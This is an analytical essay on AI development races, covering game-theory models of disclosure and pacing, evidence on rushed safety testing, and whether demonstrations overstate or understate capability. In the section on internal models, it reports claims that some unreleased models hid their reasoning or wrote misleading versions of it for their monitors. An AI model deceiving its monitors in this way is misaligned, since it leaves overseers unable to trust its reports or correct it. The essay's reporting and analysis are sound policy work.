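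Revealing capabilities has two opposite effects. Developers that turn out to be far apart compete less, and developers that turn out to be close cut safety to try to win. The second effect dominates only when decisiveness is high. When decisiveness is low, a small lead is worth little, so a developer in a close race gains almost nothing by cutting safety and stops doing it. In the example Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge of capabilities is the more dangerous condition when decisiveness is above about 6 and the safer one when it is below. With unlimited decisiveness, they reproduce the earlier result exactly.

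How decisive the AI race is depends on what one thinks the prize is. In the market for chatbots and coding tools, the lead has changed hands repeatedly, which suggests that decisiveness is low and that showing one's results does little harm. But if AI will soon build better AI, as Anthropic plans, a lead of a few months might decide the race. A developer that believes this should treat decisiveness as high, and it will find a rival's good demonstration much more alarming than a company that only wants to sell software would.

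Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as a technology gets closer, because developers can see more clearly how effort turns into results. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important findings on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments could forecast how long it would take to build a bomb, and they prioritized speed.

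The race is also more dangerous when carelessness by the loser, and not only the winner, can cause a disaster. Each developer then bears the full burden of its own caution while its rival gets part of the benefit, so both take too little care. This seems to describe AI better than a race in which only the winner's safety matters, since several companies are training and using powerful models at once.

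The paper uses Sputnik as its example of a demonstration that revealed a close race. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite program low priority, but he reversed this after the Soviet launch in October 1957. An American attempt failed that December, and another succeeded in January. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear weapons program, assembled its first weapon in 1979 and did not start a race. These cases were chosen to illustrate the paper's model, so they are weak evidence for it. The satellite race is also clearer evidence of haste than of any loss of safety.

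### When rivals see only what a developer selects

In all these models, developers learn each other's true capability. A demonstration gives them a selected view of it, and it matters who chooses what to show.

In this model, exaggeration is dangerous when it comes from the developer that is behind. If two developers have enmity 0.5 and a true gap of 0.4, the leader would normally choose a safety level of 0.8. If the laggard exaggerates its capability in a demonstration and makes the gap look like 0.1, the leader cuts its safety to 0.2 and the risk of disaster rises from 20% to 80%. If the true gap is instead 0.1 and the leader convinces the laggard that it is 0.4, the laggard sees less reason to reduce its precautions and keeps more of them. If the leader realizes this, it can raise its own safety from 0.2 to 0.5 and still win, so the risk falls from 80% to 50%.

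The cold war provides a real example. In 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that when American officials learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

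AI companies should be harder to fool than the Air Force was. A rival developer has usually run the same benchmark on its own models, so it knows how hard the questions are and which tricks raise the score. It also leaves its own failures out of its announcements and will expect others to do the same. It can buy access to a released model and test it, but it has to guess what an internal model can do, and a few impressive proofs may make it guess too high.

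Foreign governments are easier to mislead, and may not distinguish between a company and its country. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) quote research that found Chinese military researchers regarded DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. They warn that a government that expects the United States to gain an overwhelming advantage from AI might consider preventive action, or might develop its own systems more recklessly to keep up.

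### Seeing a rival stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask what makes such an agreement hard to get.

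In one model, two companies advance until each decides to stop for good. Advancing raises a company's profits but risks a disaster that would end all profits for both. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning from what they have built. If each can see immediately when the other stops, the race cannot go past the point where a company racing alone would rather stop because the risk outweighs the extra profit. At that point, either company can stop first, knowing that the other will see it and follow.

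This argument is weaker if a company learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. The company that stops first falls behind, and the danger continues until its rival notices. If the delay is long enough, both companies may rationally race forever, which makes disaster certain. Fudenberg and Koh add that this is the worst equilibrium, and that there are still others in which both companies stop.

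In their numerical example, if the rates are annual, endless racing becomes self-sustaining only when a company takes more than 15 years on average to notice that its rival has stopped. The threshold is this high because the example assumes that racing leads to disaster after one year on average, so stopping is worthwhile even if there is only a poor chance that the rival will follow. If racing were less dangerous, a shorter delay would be enough to sustain it.

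Distrust is a more serious obstacle. Suppose each company thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival would ever be willing to stop, and the other numbers stay the same. Two willing companies can still stop together on an agreed date if detection takes longer than about 28 months on average. If it takes between about 7 and 28 months, they race to disaster in every equilibrium. If it takes less than about 7 months, a willing company gains by stopping first, and disaster is no longer inevitable.

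Making detection somewhat faster can therefore do harm, because a company that will soon find out whether its rival has kept an agreement loses little by waiting and is tempted to keep racing until it has checked. If both companies do this, neither stops. Stopping first becomes attractive only when detection is very fast, because the rival then responds before the company has lost much ground.

Demonstrations can't show that a company has stopped developing more capable AI, and a company that announces nothing may just be keeping a better model private. Frequent announcements, however, give every developer new evidence that its rivals are still racing.

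### Progress that rivals cannot see yet

In September 2026, Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines whether profit-seeking companies could do this without government help. In its second model, companies can slow down and speed up again, safety research advances at a steady rate, and danger arises only when the best deployed AI model gets ahead of that research.

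A company sees what its rival has deployed, but learns about the rival's internal progress only after a deployment lag. When the danger is low, companies will not pace themselves, whatever the lag. When the danger is high enough, pacing can hold however long the lag is, because neither company wants to get ahead of safety research even if the other might. In between, pacing holds only if the lag is short, because a company that breaks the agreement builds up a lead during the lag and keeps it even after its rival finds out and starts racing.

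Some invented numbers illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose companies discount future profits at 10% a year, a year of development at full speed raises a company's profits at a rate of 50% and lowers its rival's at a rate of 45%, and safety research moves at half of full speed. If getting ahead of safety research brings disaster at a constant rate of 3% a year, pacing holds only when companies see each other's progress with a lag of less than about three and a half months. At 5% a year the limit is 16 months, and at 10% it is almost four years. The smaller companies think the danger is, the sooner they need to see each other's progress for pacing to hold.

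Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for example by letting in an outside evaluator such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). Their argument supports more disclosure, but only if it is regular and complete. When a developer publishes a proof from an internal model, rivals learn that the model exists, which shortens the lag somewhat. But the developer still chooses what to publish and when, so a company that wanted to break an agreement could publish nothing.

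AI companies already use internal systems for their own research, so a hidden lead may be worth more than the model implies. The model assumes that an internal system brings neither profit nor danger until its developer deploys it.

### Discouraging competitors and attracting them

A developer that shows partial progress may hope that rivals will give up, but it may instead persuade them that the problem can be solved. Economists who study research races have found conditions under which each outcome occurs.

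Song and Zhao (2018), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, modeled two companies that must solve a difficult and possibly impossible problem before they can work on a product. A company that solves it can announce the solution and collect a reward, but its rival can then use the solution too. In equilibrium, a company that succeeds early announces the solution, while one that succeeds later keeps quiet because its rival is losing hope and may soon quit. A company that goes long enough without succeeding gives up.

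So in this model, success attracts competition and silence discourages it. Song and Zhao note that in earlier research on patent races, firms disclose for the opposite reasons, to signal strength and commitment or to drive out competitors who dislike risk.

The rumor that started OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes is a clear case of attraction. Discouragement is harder to find among the leading developers, which have raised too much money to drop out because of one good result from a rival. It may keep other companies from entering, but nobody tracks those that considered it and decided not to.

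A company that is behind also has to consider how the leader will respond. In *Chasing Contests*, Chen and Liu (2024) studied a contest in which the leader needs one more breakthrough and the chaser needs two. The chaser keeps working at least as long when the contest's organizer hides the chaser's first breakthrough as when the organizer announces it. With a late deadline, announcing it can also make the leader work longer. A company that is catching up may therefore do better to say nothing until it has caught up.

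Openness can also increase total effort. According to *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018), competitors put in the most effort when each can see what the earlier ones did. Under the usual assumptions, five competitors who move publicly in turn put in more total effort than 24 who move at once. An organizer who wants as much research as possible should therefore make everyone's efforts public. If the research is dangerous, this result is a reason not to make them public, though the paper doesn't model danger or a choice between speed and safety.

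### What people do in a laboratory race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) had 338 people race in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

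Before running the experiment, the researchers predicted that people facing a 90% maximum would play more safely than people facing 60%, and that a player's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns, so what they found is more tentative.

The clearest pattern was imitation. An opponent's Unsafe choice nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose Unsafe in the next round. Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often, but this effect, the one in the paper's title, was weaker and statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, those who were behind were estimated to be slightly less likely to choose it again.

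If AI developers behave like these players, they will react more to seeing a rival cut corners than to seeing it pull ahead. A demonstration usually shows only that a rival has pulled ahead, while a hasty release also shows that it cut corners, so the release may do more damage. But the players always knew exactly where their opponent stood, and a setback hurt only the person who had taken the risk. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that direct evidence on AI races is limited.

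### Two code reds

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Within three weeks, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". In January 2023 the Times reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept, and had set up a fast-track "green lane" for reviewing AI products. Two Google reviewers tried to stop the launch of Bard that March because they thought it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Google released it anyway, as a limited experiment with disclaimers.

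This is the best evidence that a rival's success can make a large company less cautious, but it fits the race models poorly because Google learned little about OpenAI's technical ability. Google already had a similar chatbot, LaMDA, which it had held back partly for fear of damaging its reputation. ChatGPT's release showed that the public badly wanted such a product and would forgive its mistakes. In the first model's terms, this raised the value of winning but did not change the gap. That can be just as dangerous. With a gap of 0.4, increasing enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the risk of disaster from 20% to 60%.

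Three years later the companies changed places. Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025, and about two weeks later Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI. According to press reports of his memo, he postponed work on advertising and several other products so staff could improve ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, said the code red had helped with the model but was not the reason for releasing it that week.

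Her account is believable because a company cannot develop a new model in ten days, though it can bring forward one that is nearly finished. According to the reports, OpenAI took people off advertising and shopping features, which is a reaction to a rival but not obviously a dangerous one.

A company's own statements can make a reaction look bigger than it was. Three days before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Altman said that o3-mini was about two weeks away. After R1 came out, he wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", which made the release of o3-mini on January 31 look like a quick response.

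### Reaction or coincidence

On February 5, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within minutes of each other. TechCrunch reported that both companies had planned to launch at 10 a.m. Pacific time, and that Anthropic moved its launch up by 15 minutes.

Two companies will sometimes release on the same day by chance. Andrews and Farboodi's list of major releases has 16 in 2025, from four developers. If four companies each made four releases a year on random working days, two of them would share a date in about a third of years and release within one working day of each other in about two-thirds. Companies also avoid holidays, which makes such coincidences more common. A shared date is therefore poor evidence that one company reacted to another. The 15-minute change was probably a real reaction, but it cannot have reduced anybody's safety testing by much.

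Google's release pace in autumn 2026 is harder to interpret. Artificial Analysis counted four Google models released in seven weeks, while OpenAI and Anthropic were launching new flagships. Training a large model usually takes months, so Google must have started work on most of these before it saw what its rivals would announce. A company can also release more often by splitting one model family into several launches, without making faster progress.

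A proper test would compare the planned and actual release dates of companies' models. If releases regularly came earlier than planned after rivals' surprise announcements, that would be good evidence of a reaction. Planned dates are company secrets, so outsiders mostly learn of changes through leaks. Leaks overrepresent dramatic cases, because employees are unlikely to tell reporters about a launch that went ahead on schedule.

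### Whether safety testing got shorter

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a general pattern in which companies respond to a rival's announced breakthrough with releases of their own, often cutting short their planned safety evaluations. The best-documented case is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the company launched on May 13, 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had wanted to launch before Google and that the safety staff had nine days for testing. OpenAI told The Washington Post that it had not cut corners, though it accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

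If the Journal's account is right, OpenAI was hurrying because of a demonstration that had not happened yet. Google had announced the date of its conference months earlier, which gave every competitor a deadline. Announced dates may create more pressure than surprises do, since rivals cannot rush to act before a demonstration they don't expect.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had been giving staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its newest models, down from months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said its testing lasted six months before release. OpenAI said automation had made its tests faster. That may well be true, and the number of days is a crude measure of thoroughness. But automated tests mostly find problems somebody has already thought of, and people need time to find the others.

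Competition does not always make developers less cautious. In July 2025, Altman postponed OpenAI's open-weight model for more safety tests, in the same week that China's Moonshot AI released a strong open model. OpenAI also followed Anthropic's example by restricting GPT-5.4-Cyber, so developers evidently copy each other's caution too, whatever their motives.

OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework also allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risks have changed and to announce the adjustment publicly. The clause applies only to releases, so OpenAI could not invoke it if a rival demonstrated a dangerous model but kept it in-house.

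## Do demonstrations overstate or understate what AI can do?

When OpenAI and Google reported gold-medal scores at the 2025 Olympiad, their customers could not use either system. MathArena, a research project that tests models on new contest problems, gave the same six problems to models that were on sale. The best of them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, got about 13 points out of 42, well short of a bronze medal. Within days, the researchers Yichen Huang and Lin Yang got solutions to five of the six problems from that same model, by having it check and correct its own proofs repeatedly. (They judged the proofs themselves and at first gave the model hints on two problems, so this result is less certain.)

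| Quantity | Olympiad problems, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| What the demonstrations showed | 35 points |
| What an ordinary user got | About 13 points |
| What the same public model could do with better elicitation | Five problems, worth 35 points |
| What the developers' internal models could do | At least 35 points |

The announcements overstated what a customer could do by about 22 points, and MathArena's score may have understated what the public model could do by as much. A customer mostly needs to know what an ordinary user gets. An official worried about misuse also needs to know what a determined user could get from the model and what the developer has in-house. The same announcement can therefore overstate what the customer will get while understating the capabilities that concern the official.

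### Mistakes on easy questions

Customers who hand over routine work need a model that rarely fails at simple tasks, and a record score on a hard test does not guarantee that. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants.

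The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family.

Random mistakes alone would produce much of that drop. A model that is right 97% of the time, with its mistakes falling at random, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time, and 20 in a row 54% of the time. This matters to a business that wants to automate a job with 20 steps. But the exam tested only single questions, and an agent doing a longer job can catch some of its own mistakes.

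The choice of questions also pushes the scores down. The researchers kept an initial question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries and reviewers thought the failure would look absurd. Developers pick their models' best results for a launch page, whereas these researchers selected for failures. The 86% therefore probably underestimates how reliable the best models are on easy questions in general.

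Humanity's First Exam is still good evidence that AI models are weak at visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. Google's researchers also had little commercial reason to invent the problem, since a rival came first. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led with 92.4% on the consistency measure.

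### A hidden weakness in Go and a quiz winner in medicine

Rare mistakes become common if an opponent can provoke them. AlphaGo's 60 straight wins over professionals suggested that nobody could beat programs like it. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, a freely available Go program stronger than any human. The attacking program eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, though it was not good at Go. It let KataGo surround a small group of its stones, then surrounded KataGo's ring, and KataGo did not react until it was too late to save the ring. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player on the team, learned the trick and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program.

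KataGo's developers then trained it on positions of this type. In 2024 members of the same team tested that defense, repeated training against new attackers, and a different neural network design. Newly trained attackers still beat all three defenses most of the time, usually with variations on the original trick.

AlphaGo beat professionals, but they had never had the chance to train against it for millions of games. An adversarial program later trained that way against KataGo, another Go program, and found a trick that beat it. Nobody could try the trick on AlphaGo because DeepMind had retired it. A bank that uses a model to detect fraud is more like KataGo, because criminals can keep trying until something works.

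IBM's Watson is the standard example of a demonstration in one field that raised false hopes in another, in this case medicine. In February 2011 it beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the most successful players of the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and IBM soon promoted it for medical use. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson system to advise cancer doctors, then shelved it without using it to treat patients. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment advice from another product, Watson for Oncology, which doctors had trained partly on invented patients. IBM agreed to sell much of its health business in 2022.

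Jeopardy! was a fair test of Watson's ability to answer quiz questions. Each clue had a short answer that somebody had already written down, and Watson didn't have to respond when its confidence was low. Cancer care is different because patients' records have gaps, specialists disagree about treatment, and outcomes may take years to appear. IBM also had to build much of the medical product separately, which was easy to overlook because both products were called Watson.

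Today customers can often buy the same model that was demonstrated, so success at one job is better evidence of success at another than it was with Watson. But that evidence is still weak for jobs where nobody can quickly check the answer. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, recently added tasks that call for judgment to its tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI evaluations the models designed useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

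### What working programmers gained

AI companies have shown some of their best results in programming, and METR has tried to measure how much programmers gain from AI. From February to June 2025, it ran a trial with 16 experienced developers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. They listed 246 tasks, and METR chose at random which ones they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. Afterward, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by about 20%.

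The sixteen programmers were experts working on familiar code, and typical programmers might have gained more. The finding that has held up best is that people can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them, so enthusiastic reviews from early users are weak evidence.

In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more).

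METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand, which removed the cases where AI helps most. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and could not accurately time people who ran several agents at once. An outside re-analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found gains of 5% to 25%, depending on the context.

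The refusals are some evidence that the tools had become useful, but they are not conclusive, because the developers in the first trial also liked tools that were slowing them down.

Survey estimates are much larger. METR (2026) asked people who use AI at work how much it helped, and the median answer was that they worked three times as fast. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was finding a slowdown among its developers. METR staff, who knew about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

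Developers' own staff also report less capability than benchmarks suggest. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given chance of success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) extended METR's trend using an index of benchmark scores and estimated a time horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on September 1, at an 80% success rate. That was 133 times the figure from data on real work inside OpenAI and 177 times the figure for Google. Those ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes and nine minutes.

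Comparing the same models on both measures gives smaller ratios, 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Part of the remaining gap probably exists because staff can ask for anything, including vague or impossible things, while a benchmark's author makes sure that each task has a solution. The gap still matters to customers, because people at work do ask for vague things.

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system could still have a horizon of 12 minutes if it completes some tasks that take days but fails more than a fifth of the time on ordinary ones that take half an hour. Users can therefore learn a lot from the announcement about the system's best results, but little about what to expect from their next request.

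### What the same model can do in better hands

The clearest evidence that people underestimate models comes from experiments that change how a model is used but not the model itself. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to the questions they gave a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. Its accuracy on a set of arithmetic word problems rose from 18% to 79%. Anyone who had tested the model only without those words would have underestimated it, and might not have known there was anything left to try.

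In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed many techniques for improving a model after training, including better prompts, tools and ways of choosing among several answers. They estimated how much more computing the training would have needed to produce the same benefit. For most of the techniques it was more than five times as much, and for some it was more than 20. They took these figures from published studies, which tend to report a technique on the tasks where it works best, so the typical gain on a new task is probably smaller.

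Developers have since built many of these tricks into their products. Models now reason step by step without being told to, which has probably narrowed the gap between a casual user and an expert on simple questions. The gap remains on long tasks, where two memory settings roughly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026.

Scores on that benchmark rose from under 1% in March to 79% with the standard setup in November, mostly because the models improved. The March score fairly described what people could buy that month, but anyone who took it to mean that AI would fail such puzzles for years was wrong by the autumn. Low scores on new tests also attract headlines, and they may go out of date faster than developers' boasts.

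Tests can also be too easy to show how good a model is. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 before its June release, the model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests. METR used 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability. The model also misread subtle instructions and made poor choices about what to measure in an open-ended research task. On the available evidence, METR judged that the model probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

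### Models that stay inside the company

Developers have given only a partial view of their strongest models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some described models that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

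The sources were anonymous, and the report gives no test scores. Employees often own shares in their companies and might gain from stories about powerful models, but news of a model that can never be sold is unlikely to help shareholders. The sources' account also fits the mathematical proofs that both companies produced with unreleased models. The internal models are plausibly stronger, but it is hard to tell by how much.

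OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold models back even if doing so had downsides. Some people inside the companies want to permanently reserve future models for internal use. If the companies did that, the public would have to judge the most capable AI almost entirely from demonstrations.

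*OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, says that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published data on the early training of the company's internal models. For one unreleased model, a key measure had fallen to 0.732. Other developers can compare this figure with their own training records, but customers and officials can learn almost nothing from it about which tasks the model could do.

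Unequal access to computing makes the gap between what labs and subscribers can do look larger than the difference between their models alone. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes a research run at Anthropic that produced 31 million tokens in about 36 hours, worth roughly $1,250 at the list price of the best public models. Parekh estimates that a subscriber who used a $200 monthly plan to its limit would get about 3 million tokens in the same time. Any company can pay $1,250 for more computing if it expects the answer to be worth that, but it cannot buy access to the unreleased model.

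METR has had the closest outside look at how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which gave it extensive private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), most of the METR staff involved judged that AI was probably making Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. Readers cannot follow the reasoning very far because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where the redactions mattered, and it warned that much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations.

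### Why a developer might look weaker than it is

Competition is the most obvious reason for developers to hold back what they have. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A model that speeds up research is also worth more to its developer while competitors don't have it. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, calling Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage" in the period before its general release. He said it had let the company bring some plans forward by six months. This weakens the usual reason for showing a model early, which is that a secret model earns nothing.

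Regulation is another possible reason. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

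The difference is tiny, but Anthropic's own safety rules treat a doubling as a threshold for more serious risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public sentence may have been accurate, but it left out how close the judgment was. The published evidence doesn't show whether Anthropic worded it that way to avoid attention. Anthropic thought its private estimate was more likely too high than too low, which is a fair reason for the wording.

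A developer may also have security reasons to withhold details about a model. Announcing that it can break into computers makes it a more attractive target for thieves, and describing its safeguards in detail can help people get around them. These are good reasons, but they are also convenient for a company that would prefer not to answer questions.

### What developers could disclose

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose specific questions for developers to answer. They cover any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use it too. A developer would report:

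- how its internal models differ from its public ones, and how they score on a few benchmarks related to AI research;
- which jobs they do, and whether they work without human direction for minutes, hours or days;
- which safeguards it uses, and how it has tried to defeat them;
- who may use the models, and for what.

Charnock and colleagues propose updating the benchmark scores with each major internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes first. The fixed schedule would stop developers from choosing when to reveal their progress. They acknowledge that the best models may be close to full marks on some of the suggested benchmarks, so the scores could soon stop showing progress.

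They also accept that disclosure could make competition worse. If a company revealed that it was moving much of its computing to internal research, its rivals might feel they had to do the same. They propose publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details only to regulators and trusted evaluators. That would reassure officials more than rivals, who would still have to guess at some of what they most want to know.

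Existing rules only partly cover the disclosure of internal AI use. California's SB 53 requires large developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a description of how a model has been used, including in developing other models. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies what developers must disclose about internal deployments.

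Naam calls Anthropic's redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress, and praises OpenAI for publishing more. The criticism is reasonable, though publishing everything would help the competitors that Anthropic says are moving too fast. A better compromise would be to let the evaluator decide which redactions are necessary. For METR's assessment, Anthropic had the right to remove any information that was not already public.

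### A fair test

The evidence so far comes from cases that somebody had a reason to examine. A fair test would take every headline demonstration from a given year and record what independent users could reproduce immediately and twelve months later. The four cases here are hand-picked and only illustrate the method.

| Demonstration | What outsiders could get at first | About twelve months later |
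|---|---|---|
| Gemini video, December 2023: live conversation about what a camera sees | Answers about still pictures from a smaller model | Live video conversation, in a test version for developers |
| New Siri, June 2024 | Nothing | Nothing |
| o3 on the original ARC-AGI, December 2024: 87.5% | Nothing until April, then 53% | 90.5% from GPT-5.2 Pro, at about $12 a puzzle |
| Olympiad gold, July 2025: 35 of 42 points | About 13 points, or more with expert help | 42 points on the 2026 problems, in Deedy Das's informal test |

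In three of the four cases, the demonstration overstated what people could do with the products available at the time, but a year later they could do about as well or better. Siri is the exception. If most demonstrations from a full year followed the Siri pattern, audiences should discount them heavily. Demonstrations would still overstate current products if most followed the other three, but they would predict the next year's products fairly well.

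To answer this question, researchers would have to list the demonstrations before looking at the outcomes, as in a study of share prices. They could take the main claim from every model launch and research announcement by, say, the six largest developers. For each claim, they would record what an ordinary customer could get at the normal price and, separately, what an expert could get from the same model. To test claims about proofs, they would need new problems of similar difficulty. If outsiders had no way to try something, the researchers should note that and not count the claim as false.

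Such a study would be affordable. ARC Prize's standard run of GPT-6 Astra cost about $26,000, so 50 tests at that price would cost $1.3 million. Internal models would be harder to include, because only the developer knows when a model first had a given ability. The disclosures that Charnock and colleagues propose could eventually supply some of those dates.

Nobody appears to have published a study that follows up on a whole year's demonstrations. ARC Prize and Epoch AI have retested only individual models, such as o3, after their release. Researchers could begin with 2025, since twelve months have passed for almost all of that year's demonstrations. They would have to rely on old test records for what users could do at the time, because developers have withdrawn some of the models.
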